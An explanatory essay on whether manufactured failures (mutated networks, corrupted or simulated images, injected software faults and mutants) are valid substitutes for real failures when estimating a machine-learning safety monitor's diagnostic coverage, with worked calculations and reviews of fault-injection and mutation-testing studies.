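# Whether mutated, corrupted and synthetic failures represent real machine-learning failures

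## Why monitors are tested on manufactured failures

A safety monitor is a component that observes a machine-learning system in operation and raises an alarm when it classifies an output as unsafe or unreliable. Engineers add one because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of a written specification and can be wrong without any outward sign. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so its own confidence scores are a poor basis for an alarm.

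Before relying on a monitor, its developers want to know what share of the network's dangerous failures it will catch. Real failures are scarce, so developers make their own to test it on by damaging the network, distorting its images, simulating bad weather or generating difficult cases. But a monitor may do well on these failures and badly on the ones that happen in service.

In a car with a camera-based pedestrian detector, a neural network marks the people in each camera image, and a monitor can order the car to slow down. The worst case is that the network misses a pedestrian and the monitor does not slow the car. A simpler safeguard, such as a laser that senses obstacles, would not do the same job. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, and that a car that stops for every obstacle is hardly usable.

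The monitor can also slow the car when there is no danger. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore scores a monitor on both how much safety it adds and how much it reduces availability, the system's ability to carry out its task. A monitor that always ordered the car to slow down would catch every missed pedestrian, so a detection figure is of little use without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which the monitor raises an alarm.

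### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before something activates it.

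Suppose that annotators forgot to mark people pushing bicycles in the training images. That omission leaves a fault in the network. When someone pushing a bicycle steps into the road, the network computes too low a score for that part of the image, which is an error, and its output leaves the person out, which is a failure of the detector. For the car as a whole, this output is still only an error, because the monitor may slow the car in time. Work on monitors usually treats the network alone as the system, so a missed pedestrian counts as a failure whether or not the car hits anyone.

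### Diagnostic coverage

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems and whether they will work when someone needs them. Its measure for a monitor is diagnostic coverage. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the formula that the general standard, IEC 61508, requires:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{D}} = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD}+\lambda_{DU}}$$

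λ is a failure rate, usually per hour. λ<sub>D</sub> is the rate of all dangerous failures, which are those that impede or disable a safety action. λ<sub>DD</sub> is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and λ<sub>DU</sub> is the rate of those they miss. Lundteigen interprets the ratio λ<sub>DD</sub>/λ<sub>D</sub> as the probability that the diagnostics detect a failure, given that it is dangerous.

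Diagnostic coverage depends on how often each dangerous failure occurs. If a circuit has three dangerous failure modes that occur 60, 30 and 10 times per billion hours, and its self-test detects the two most common, its diagnostic coverage is 90/100, or 90%. Counting failure modes without their rates would give two out of three. That count is closer to *fault coverage*, which Electropedia (2015) defines as the proportion of faults that can be detected under given conditions, without mentioning how often each one occurs.

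For hardware, engineers can fill in the formula part by part. They break the device into components, list the ways each can fail, classify these as dangerous or safe and detected or undetected, assign each a rate from a data handbook, and add up the rates. A typical line, from an *FMEA handout*, pairs program memory whose bits stick at one value with an eight-bit signature check, and rates the coverage "medium". Even for hardware, the result is less certain than the formula suggests. Lundteigen notes that manufacturers' rates leave out systematic faults, such as design flaws and wrong installation, which probably account for most failures in actual use.

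The same method works for faults in the hardware a neural network runs on. *ESupNNet* (2026) deals with soft errors, which corrupt a network's stored weights. A small supervising network reads the main network's outputs and flags classifications that look corrupted. An engineer can alter weights one at a time, see which alterations cause a wrong output, and count how many of those the supervisor flags.

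None of this covers a network that misses a pedestrian while its memory is intact. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates the two cases in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to its possible causes. One entry is for random hardware failures and another is for a learned sign detector that performs insufficiently. It is hard to see what a catalogue for the second entry would list, because a single weight in a network has no function of its own that could fail, and nobody can write down in full what the network ought to do. "Detect all pedestrians", for example, leaves open whether to include a person in a wheelchair or a person half hidden behind a van. Practitioners run into this problem when they design monitors. Those interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*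 (2023) said they lacked insight into how their models fail and had trouble finding conditions for a monitor to check.

The formula does not strictly need a catalogue, because a manufacturer could drive, count the pedestrians its network dangerously missed, and count how often the monitor reacted. But if the detector had one dangerous miss in 10,000 hours, a fleet would need a million hours to collect a hundred of them. Someone would also have to notice each miss, and when neither the network nor the monitor reacts, the car's log looks the same as if no pedestrian had been there. Developers also retrain their networks, so last year's failures may not be failures of this year's network. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, want monitor designers to plan for this retraining.

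Searching existing recordings for hard cases is quicker, but it can bias the collection. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) uses a second detector to pick out images that probably contain distant, crowded or half-hidden pedestrians, and cautions that this second detector may miss the same pedestrians as the detector under test. Its evaluation therefore relies on human annotations.

### What the standards bodies offer

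ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, addresses the use of machine learning in safety functions. India adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes a supervisory monitor that detects potentially unsafe actions and triggers a move to a safe state. It advises developers of such a monitor to consider which faults it detects, how those faults appear at runtime, how different monitors perform on benchmarks, and what intervention follows an alarm. This advice does not include a way to convert a benchmark score into a coverage figure. The passage on fault models lists where to look for machine-learning faults (the data sets, the model and the learning process) but does not specify the faults. The section on statistical evaluation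 does state the assumption on which any coverage figure would rest, that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data the system meets in production.

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no binding requirements. The certification company Nemko describes it as a foundation for a forthcoming specification, TS 22440. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered the project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain the requirements. The comment period on the committee draft of *Part 3*, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

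### Where failures come from and what imitates them

A failure of the pedestrian detector can originate in development, for example when someone mislabels training images or leaves out a step that prepares the images for the network. The fault is present before the car is sold, but may stay dormant until the car encounters a pedestrian who triggers it.

Failures can also arise when the surroundings or the sensor change the input. Ferreira and colleagues mention defective pixels and sensor noise, as well as snow, fog and darkness. They also discuss changes in what the camera sees, such as people in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer images. The network may be as good as its developers could make it and still fail, because the image differs from those it was trained on.

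A soundly trained network also sometimes gets an ordinary-looking image wrong. For example, it may miss a pedestrian on a clear day with a clean lens. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, gave the right first answer for close to 91% of test images from the same source as its training images. It got roughly one image in eleven wrong, with no fog or obvious mistake in development to explain the errors.

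These origins can overlap. A detector may fail in fog because nobody collected foggy images, and an engineer could fairly call that a development fault. The distinction still matters for monitors. A monitor that compares each image with the training data has a fair chance of reacting to fog, but very little chance of reacting to an ordinary image that the network gets wrong. It may also raise an alarm at an unusual image that the network handles correctly. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch rather than by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs.

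Developers have four common ways to manufacture failures, and each imitates one of these origins more than the others.

- **Mutated networks.** A mutation operator is a rule that plants one small fault in a training set-up or a trained network, for instance by corrupting some labels or altering some weights. The result, called a mutant, imitates a mistake in development.
- **Corrupted images.** A corruption suite applies a fixed set of distortions, such as noise, blur or painted-on fog, to ordinary test images at several strengths. It imitates inputs that the sensor or the surroundings have changed.
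- **Simulated weather and scenes.** A driving simulator builds the whole scene, so that rain or low sun affects the road, the cars and the people in it together. It also imitates changes in the surroundings, but by modelling their causes instead of retouching a finished picture.
- **Generated edge cases.** A generative model or a search procedure produces plausible images that the network gets wrong. Of the four, this comes closest to the errors of a sound network on ordinary-looking input.

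### Ranking monitors and stating a coverage figure

A developer choosing between two monitors only needs to know which is better. Suppose that monitor A detects 90% of a set of synthetic failures and monitor B detects 70%, while on natural failures they would detect 60% and 40%. The synthetic set overstates both detection rates by 30 percentage points but still identifies the better monitor. However, a synthetic set can also rank monitors incorrectly. For example, a monitor that measures image sharpness would do well on a set of blurred pictures but be useless when the network misses a wheelchair user who is in perfect focus.

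A safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe enough, needs more than a ranking of monitors. If it relies on 90% coverage, the monitor has to catch about 90% of the dangerous failures that occur on the road. Whether it does depends on how common each class of failure is in service and whether the monitor catches synthetic failures in a class as readily as natural ones.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor on a perception network in 100 challenging simulated driving scenarios. The network fell short of its safety requirement in 31 of them, each time without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of the 31, a detection rate of 93.5%, including failures involving a partly hidden pedestrian on a sidewalk and a turn straight into a low sun. This is decent evidence that the monitor responds to such situations, but it doesn't establish a diagnostic coverage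 of 93.5%. That would require hidden pedestrians and low sun to cause the same share of failures in traffic as in the simulator, which the experiment was not designed to test. The paper attributes at least one of the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but the miss still counts against coverage because the failure went undetected.

TR 5469 recommends adding extra examples of rare but high-impact events, so that their frequency in the data follows their risk rather than their actual probability. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but diagnostic coverage requires failures to be weighted by their actual probability. A detection rate measured on such data therefore has to be reweighted before it can be used to estimate diagnostic coverage.

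Even when a test set weights the classes of failure correctly, the detection rate it measures within a single class can be badly wrong. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, judged whether a robot had succeeded at its task. One class of failure was the "hover", near the rim of a tray. The model accepted none of the 160 hovers in the original diagnostic set as successes, a detection rate of 100%. In an extended set it accepted 148 of 160, a detection rate of 7.5%. The original hovers were above the rim, while the robot's later runs also produced lower ones. In those runs, hovers made up 81% of the failures that the model accepted as successes.

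## How a detection rate becomes a coverage estimate

A short calculation separates the error due to a test's mix of failure classes from the error due to using synthetic failures within each class.

Divide the network's dangerous failures into classes, such as errors in fog and errors in darkness, and number the classes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let p(k) be class k's share of the failures in service, and let d(k) be the share of its natural failures that the monitor detects. If class k occurs at rate λ<sub>k</sub>, then p(k) is λ<sub>k</sub>/λ<sub>D</sub>, and the monitor detects failures of that class at rate λ<sub>k</sub>d(k). Adding up the classes turns the ratio λ<sub>DD</sub>/λ<sub>D</sub> into a weighted average:

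$$DC = \sum_k p(k)\,d(k)$$

A test has its own version of both quantities. Let q(k) be class k's share of the synthetic failures, and d′(k) the monitor's detection rate on them. The measured rate is

$$M = \sum_k q(k)\,d'(k)$$

To compare the two, subtract DC from M, and add and subtract Σp(k)d′(k) along the way:

$$M - DC = \sum_k \bigl(q(k)-p(k)\bigr)\,d'(k) \;+\; \sum_k p(k)\,\bigl(d'(k)-d(k)\bigr)$$

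The sum containing q − p is the mix error. It is zero if the classes occur in the same proportions in the test as in service, or if the monitor detects every class equally well. The sum containing d′ − d is the resemblance error, which is zero if the monitor detects synthetic and natural failures equally often in every class.

### A worked example

Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector's monitor on blurred, foggy and darkened images in which the detector misses someone. In service, the detector also misses people in clear, ordinary-looking images, which the test leaves out.

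| Failure class | Share of test, q | Synthetic detection rate, d′ | Share in service, p | Natural detection rate, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Fog | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Darkness | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Clear images | 0 | none | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The developers measure 95.5%. Replacing the test's numbers with those from service, one kind at a time, gives the following results.

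| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure on the test | 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 | 95.5% |
| Correct the mix of tested classes | 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90 | 92.6% |
| Use natural detection rates | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.70 | 79.0% |
| Add the untested class | 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.40 | 59.5% |

The weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 are the shares of blur, fog and darkness among the failures that the three cause together. Those failures are half of all failures in service, so each weight is twice that cause's share of the total.

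Out of 1,000 dangerous misses by the detector, the monitor lets 405 through, nine times the 45 expected from the test.

The effect of correcting the mix depends on the order of the corrections. Here the mix is corrected first, which lowers the result by only 2.9 percentage points. If the developers corrected the detection rates first, the result would fall from 95.5% to 88.5%, and correcting the mix would then lower it by another 9.5 points to 79.0%. The order matters because darkness is more common in service than in the test and is also the tested class in which the synthetic images most overstate the monitor's detection rate. The total reduction is 16.5 points in either order.

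### Classes missing from the test

The largest drop in the example, 19.5 points, comes from the clear images. The formula for the gap cannot handle them directly, because a class that is missing from the test has no synthetic detection rate d′(k). Let u be the share of failures in service that belong to untested classes, D<sub>T</sub> the coverage within the tested classes and D<sub>U</sub> the coverage within the untested ones. Then

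$$DC = (1-u)\,D_T + u\,D_U$$

Nobody has measured D<sub>U</sub>, but it must be between 0 and 1, so

$$(1-u)\,D_T \;\le\; DC \;\le\; (1-u)\,D_T + u$$

In the example, u is 0.5 and D<sub>T</sub> is 0.79. A developer who knew both numbers could conclude only that coverage is between 39.5% and 89.5%. The width of this interval equals u, so testing more failures in the other classes would not narrow it.

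Developers usually don't know u either. If they can show it is at most some value, the same bounds hold with that value in place of u. Suppose the monitor detects 95.5% of natural failures in the tested classes. To claim 90% coverage without more testing, the developers would have to show that untested classes cause at most 5.8% of failures in service. The synthetic test can't show this, because the developers chose which classes to put in it.

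Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, study the same problem for checkers, which monitor ordinary software. They point out that a change in the mix of faults or inputs could in principle move a checker's coverage to any value from 0 to 1. They think the extremes are unlikely, but argue that a coverage figure from an artificial environment is useless without some reasoning about how large its error might be.

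### Why the gap can have either sign

Every correction in the example lowers the result, but a test can also understate coverage. Following TR 5469's advice to add extra examples of rare, high-impact events will have this effect if the monitor is bad at detecting those events. If blur caused 80% of the failures in service, fog 15% and darkness 5%, and the monitor detected natural failures as often as synthetic ones, coverage would be 97.2%, higher than the measured 95.5%.

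The resemblance error can also be negative. A search for failures that fall just short of the monitor's alarm threshold will collect synthetic failures that are harder to catch than most natural ones.

The two errors can also cancel. If the mix raises the measured rate by five points and poor resemblance lowers it by five, the measured rate equals the true coverage. But the errors may no longer cancel when winter brings more fog and darkness.

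Using the wrong weights can also make the estimate too high or too low. An operator may use the share of driving that takes place in fog as p(k), instead of the share of the network's failures, because it is much easier to find out. Suppose that 90% of encounters with pedestrians happen in clear weather, where the network misses 1 person in 1,000, and 10% happen in fog, where it misses 9 in 1,000. Each condition then causes half of the misses. If the monitor catches 40% of the misses in clear weather and 90% of those in fog, its coverage is 65%, but weighting by encounters gives 45%. If the two detection rates are swapped, coverage is still 65%, but weighting by encounters gives 85%.

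Popov and Strigini derive the general form of this error. If θ is the network's probability of failure under a given condition, C is the monitor's coverage there, and E is an average over conditions weighted by how often they occur, then

$$DC = E[C] + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta, C)}{E[\theta]}$$

The covariance is positive if the monitor does best where the network fails most, and negative if it does worst there. A developer doesn't know which is the case, so weighting by driving conditions doesn't even give a lower bound.

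Coverage also changes when developers retrain the network. Suppose a network has 100 dangerous failures a year and the monitor catches 90 of them. Retraining then eliminates 80 failures, all of which the monitor used to catch. Coverage falls from 90% to 50%, although the monitor still misses ten failures a year. Popov and Strigini describe a worse case in ordinary software, where a repair removes a fault whose failures the checker caught and introduces one whose failures it misses. They conclude that a checker's coverage has no meaning until someone specifies what it is checking. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* likewise states that its scores are valid only for a particular network in particular operating conditions.

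### What more trials and high correlations leave unknown

Suppose the developers draw 1,000 failures at random from their synthetic collection and the monitor detects 955. The usual 95% confidence interval is 95.5% ± 1.3 percentage points. With 100,000 failures and the same detection rate, the margin shrinks to about 0.13 points, but the coverage in the example is still 59.5%. The interval shows how far the result might be from the score on an unlimited supply of failures made in the same way. It doesn't account for the difference between those failures and natural ones, so a larger test mostly makes the developers more confident in an incorrect coverage estimate.

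Engineers have long treated sampling error and bias as separate problems. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) recommends running a large number of experiments to increase confidence in an estimate, and drawing both the faults and the system's activity at random from those expected in operation to minimise bias.

A high correlation between synthetic and natural scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the calculation subtracts each set's average from its scores. Suppose researchers score ten monitors on both kinds of failure and find a correlation of 1.0. The natural scores could all be 5 points below the synthetic ones, or all 50 points below, and the correlation would be the same. If an eleventh monitor then scored 95% on the synthetic failures, its natural score might be 90% or 45%.

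The correlation supports a ranking of those ten monitors. To turn a synthetic score into a coverage estimate, the researchers would also need to fit a line relating the two sets of scores, which requires natural failures. They would then need a reason to think that an eleventh monitor lies on that line, because a monitor of a new design, or an existing monitor on a retrained network, might not.

### Altered inputs that cause no failure

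The calculation so far assumes that every item in the test is a failure. But the network may still handle an image with added fog correctly. Counting correctly handled inputs as failures makes the denominator of the detection rate too large.

Suppose developers add fog to 1,000 images and the network still finds the pedestrian in 800 of them, so the test contains 200 failures. A monitor that reacts to fog raises an alarm on 700 images, of which the network got 600 right and 100 wrong. Counting every foggy image as a failure gives an apparent detection rate of 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The real detection rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and the false-alarm rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%.

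The same mistake can make a good monitor look poor. If a monitor raises an alarm on 190 of the 200 failures and on nothing else, its detection rate is 95%, but dividing those 190 alarms by all 1,000 images gives 19%. A developer who compared the two monitors this way would choose the fog detector over this one.

The remedy is to check the network's output on every altered input and count the inputs it still gets right in the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* scores monitors of image classifiers on their ability to detect errors, and it counts an input against safety only if the classifier is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm.

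Fault injection, which means planting faults in a computer system to see how it responds, has the same difficulty. A planted fault may never produce an error, and Arlat and colleagues call such an experiment non-significant when the aim is to measure coverage of errors. Constantinescu (1995), in *Using multi-stage and stratified sampling for inferring fault-coverage probabilities*, treats the resulting statistical error as a "nonresponse problem".

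Planted faults often cause no observed failure. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) planted 122 faults, one per run, in OpenStack, a cloud platform, and observed no failure in 57 of the runs. In six of these, the workload never executed the faulty code. In the other 51 the code ran, but the researchers could not tell whether OpenStack had absorbed the error, the workload had failed to expose it, or the altered code was equivalent to the original.

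### Representative faults in dependability research

If a test drew its failures at random from those that occur in service, both errors would disappear, apart from chance variation. Dependability researchers have been trying to approximate such sampling with injected faults since long before neural networks were monitored.

Powell and colleagues developed estimators for coverage in 1995. According to *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999), that work studied simple random sampling from all combinations of fault and system activity, as well as stratified sampling, in which an engineer divides the combinations into groups and samples each group. To estimate overall coverage from the groups, the engineer needs to know how often each one occurs, which corresponds to p(k). The 1999 paper refines the confidence limits around such estimates,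 which helps with chance variation, but the engineer still needs another source for p(k).

A coverage estimate depends on what the system is processing as well as on the fault. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected errors into a microprocessor while it processed different input sequences. The estimated share of undetected errors varied by more than five percentage points between sequences. For a mechanism with coverage of around 95%, a difference of that size could mean missing one error in ten rather than one in twenty.

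Some faults are easy to sample faithfully. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer that cosmic rays occasionally disturb. An engineer can expose it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spread over the machine. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to think the kinds of fault change, so the measured coverage should hold in normal use. The argument fails if faults occur so often that the computer is still recovering from one when the next arrives, but the engineer can check for that by measuring how long recovery takes.

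No such physical argument exists for bugs, which come from human mistakes. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) instead used field data from one release of a large IBM operating system in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*. Natella (2011) describes their procedure in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*. For each of 408 bugs that IBM had found in the field and fixed, they recorded the type of bug, the type of error it caused in memory, the component it was in and the condition that triggered it. They then scanned the program for places where each combination of bug and error could occur, and sampled from these places in the same proportions as in the field data. They also matched the workload to field conditions, where about 70% of the bugs had surfaced in normal operation and 18% while the system was handling an exception or recovering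 from an earlier failure.

This is a direct attempt to make q equal to p. But as Natella notes, it requires years of failure data from the system under test, which a new system doesn't have.

Duraes and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, looked for proportions of bug types that would hold for software in general. They classified 668 bugs from the published corrections to 12 open-source programs, according to the summary by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues in *Field Studies on Resilience*. Mistakes in an algorithm made up 40% of these bugs, compared with 43% in the IBM data once the researchers had excluded timing bugs, which their own sources did not record. Wrong or missing assignments of values made up 21% of the open-source bugs and 22% of the IBM bugs. The largest difference was in missing or incorrect checks, at 25% and 17% respectively. Given how different the programs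 were, the agreement is encouraging.

Duraes and Madeira built an injection technique, G-SWFIT, on these findings. They identified 18 bug types as common enough to represent bugs found in the field, and Natella reports that these types cover 67.6% of the bugs they collected. Nearly a third of the bugs therefore belong to types that a test using G-SWFIT leaves out. If those types also caused a third of the failures, the bounds on coverage would be more than 30 points apart. Their actual share of the failures is unknown, because a collection of bug fixes counts each bug once, however often it made the program fail.

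Natella then tested whether the bugs that G-SWFIT plants resemble those that reach users. A bug in released software must have escaped the developers' tests, so a planted bug that those tests catch easily is a poor imitation of one. Natella planted about 76,000 bugs in two database systems, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and in RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. Natella ran each faulty version against 50 of the developers' test cases, for a total of more than 3.8 million experiments, and classed a bug as unrepresentative if more than half of the test cases detected it.

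The 2013 journal paper *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* reports that, by this measure, 14.57% of the planted bugs were unrepresentative in MySQL, 23.13% in PostgreSQL and 72.23% in RTEMS. RTEMS is much smaller than the other two, and its full test suite executes 96% of its code, so few planted bugs can go undetected.

The threshold of one half has little effect on these figures, since most bugs were detected by either fewer than 20% of the test cases or more than 90%. But it is lenient, because developers who run all 50 test cases will notice a bug that only five of them detect, and will probably fix it before release. A stricter rule would have classed more of the planted bugs as unrepresentative. The bugs that hardly any test case detected do seem to be well hidden. When Natella ran 9,280 of them in MySQL for 30 minutes each under a demanding database workload,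 only 2.44% caused a failure.

A bug's location made a significant difference to whether it was representative, but its type did not. This is a problem for the earlier work, which had concentrated on getting the types right. A test can match the proportions of bug types found in the field and still contain many bugs that would have been caught before release, because the developer's classes of bug don't separate failures that are easy to detect from those that are hard.

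Natella measured how often test cases detected the bugs, so the results don't show how often a monitor would catch them. But failures that most tests reveal are plausibly also easier for a monitor to catch. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures from the conspicuous bugs and 60% of failures from the hidden ones. If each planted bug contributed equally to the score, the RTEMS mix would give a detection rate of 85%, while coverage of the bugs that reach users would be closer to 60%.

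Popov and Strigini doubt that detection rates for planted bugs can even rank products correctly. Each faulty version contains one planted bug besides the program's real ones, and the chance of catching the planted bug may be unrelated to the chance of catching any of the real ones. The best of several products could therefore get the worst score. Popov and Strigini want researchers to compare predictions from fault injection with measurements from real operation, since a method with wrong assumptions may still be accurate enough for some purposes.

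A recent approach learns faults from examples. *PyResBugs* (2025) collects 5,007 bugs that survived into released Python software, because fixed lists of fault types capture such bugs poorly, and pairs each with the corrected code. De Rosa and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on this collection and compared the models' faults with those from ProFIPy, a tool that applies fixed rules.

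The three methods produced different mixes of failure in Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines. Silent failures, in which OpenStack reported success but the result was unusable, made up 7 of 16 failures from ProFIPy's faults, 4 of 15 from Qwen's and 2 of 13 from DeepSeek's. A hypothetical monitor that caught everything except silent failures would therefore detect 56%, 73% or 85% of failures, depending on which method made the faults. The counts are small, but the three methods ranked in the same order when De Rosa and colleagues compared only the 20 Nova functions that all three had altered. Without data on failures in real use, nobody can tell which rate is closest to the monitor's coverage.

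Mutation testing also plants small faults in programs, but its purpose is to improve a set of tests. Its operators therefore don't have to reproduce the frequencies of real bugs, and Natella counts 71 operators in one proposal for C, compared with 13 fault types in G-SWFIT. Mutation testing relies instead on coupling, the claim that tests that detect small planted faults also detect more complex real faults.

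## The coupling assumption in software testing

The course notes *Lecture 2* illustrate mutation testing with a short program that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
if a < b:
    return a
return b
```

A mutation operator that swaps comparisons can turn `<` into `>`, so that the mutant returns the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. A test with the input (1, 2) kills this mutant, because the original returns 1 and the mutant returns 2. A test with the input (2, 2) does not, because both return 2.

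The table below adds two more mutants. One changes `<` to `<=`, and the other deletes the first two lines, so it always returns b. The last column shows a program that always returns a because of a programmer's mistake, not a mutation operator.

| Input (a, b) | Original | `>` mutant | `<=` mutant | Deletion mutant | Programmer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
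| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite kills. The `<=` mutant always gives the same result as the original, so no test can kill it. Testers call such mutants equivalent and try to leave them out of the score, although no algorithm can identify all of them. The input (2, 1) kills one of the other two mutants, for a score of 50%, and (1, 2) kills both, for a score of 100%.

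But (2, 1) reveals the programmer's mistake and (1, 2) does not, so the suite with the perfect score misses a real fault that the lower-scoring suite finds. Adding an operator that replaces the condition with "true" would help here, because it would produce exactly this mistake as a mutant. In general, though, a mutation score is informative about real faults only if tests that kill mutants also detect programmers' mistakes.

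### The two hypotheses

In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) used the term "coupling effect" to mean that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors are also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) quote a stronger wording, which says that tests that distinguish a correct program from every version with a simple error are "so sensitive" that they also distinguish it from versions with more complex errors.

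The other hypothesis, known as the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a program's author is competent and understands the task well, so a program that is wrong is still close to being right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues make this assumption in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. It is the reason for planting small faults, and coupling extends the argument to larger ones.

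Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations*, consider the competent programmer hypothesis fairly obviously false if it means that the first version of a large program is close to correct. They point out that mutation testing needs only the weaker claim that each fault is a small departure from correct code.

Jeff Offutt tested coupling by treating a complex fault as a combination of several simple ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, report that his results supported the claim that tests which detect the simple faults also detect the combinations. This is evidence that faults do not usually mask one another. But he combined only mutants, so the results do not show that such tests would also detect a fault that is not a combination of small slips, such as a wrong choice of algorithm.

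### Tests of coupling on real faults

Andrews and colleagues compared mutants with real faults in Space, a 5,905-line program developed at the European Space Agency. They used 38 faulty versions of the program, each containing a fault that developers had corrected during testing or use, and a tenth of its 11,379 mutants. They ran 5,000 randomly drawn suites of 100 tests each on both sets. On average, the suites detected 77% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants.

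The averages are very close, but the scores of some individual suites were further apart. The best suite on the real faults detected 97% of them, but no suite killed more than 82% of the mutants, so its mutation score was at least 15 percentage points too low. The worst suite detected 53% of the faults, but every suite killed at least 65% of the mutants, so its mutation score was at least 12 points too high.

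In seven smaller programs with hand-planted faults, the suites detected mutants more easily than faults, by 22 points on average. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones. Gopinath and colleagues object that the people who prepared those programs had discarded 168 faults as too easy or too hard and kept only 130, so the comparison shows little about hand-planted faults in general. They also argue that one program with real faults is not enough to generalise from. Namin and Kakarla later used the same 38 faults with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and fault detection.

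Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they prepared two versions of the program that differed only by the repair, and pairs of test suites that differed by one test, which failed on the faulty version. If adding that test detected mutants the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled. By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant.

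The other 95 faults show the limits of mutation operators. In 25 cases, a stronger version of an existing operator would have helped, for example one that swaps two arguments of the same type. Another 7 needed a new operator. For the remaining 63, about 17% of the total, Just and colleagues saw no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the programmer had used an incorrect algorithm. Another fault came from a line that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by comparing their product with zero. The computer can round the product of two very small numbers to zero, and no simple operator imitates that mistake.

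A team at Google repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 1,502 high-priority bugs in four programming languages and almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, the tests that came with the repair killed a mutant that had survived the earlier tests. The team examined 50 of the uncoupled bugs and found no obvious mutation operator for 23 of them, including bugs in configurations and high-level specifications. Laurent and colleagues revisited the question with an expanded collection of Java faults. According to the programme of ICST (2022), a software-testing conference, they found that coupling mostly holds but that capturing all faults would take additional operators.

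The agreement between these results is good evidence that coupling is common in well-tested programs. However, they measure whether a test that detects a fault also kills a mutant, while the hypothesis is that tests that kill mutants also detect faults. For example, suppose the program that returns the smaller number has only the test (2, 2). Adding (2, 1) reveals the programmer's mistake and also kills the `>` mutant, so the fault counts as coupled. But a developer trying to kill the `>` mutant could instead add (1, 2), which does not reveal the mistake.

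*On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning-based Mutant Selection*, by Ojdanic, Khanfir and colleagues, comes closer to testing what matters, whether tests written to kill mutants also reveal real faults. It models a developer who writes such tests for 509 real Java faults. Tests written for the mutants of IBIR, a tool that reverses common bug repairs, would reveal about 90% of the faults, compared with about 73% for PiTest, which applies fixed rules, and 74% for µBERT, which lets a language model replace parts of the code. But IBIR produced twice as many mutants as PiTest, and the three tools performed similarly once the comparison allowed for effort, so how well coupling works depends partly on how many mutants a developer is willing to deal with.

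### Resemblance in code and in behaviour

Real faults rarely look like mutants. Gopinath and colleagues collected changes from more than 5,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell, and trained a classifier that identified bug repairs with about 79% accuracy. Repairs typically involved three or four tokens (the smallest units of code, such as names and operators) and seldom matched any traditional mutation operator. They also cite an earlier study of the typesetting program TeX, in which only 21% of 296 errors were confined to a single token.

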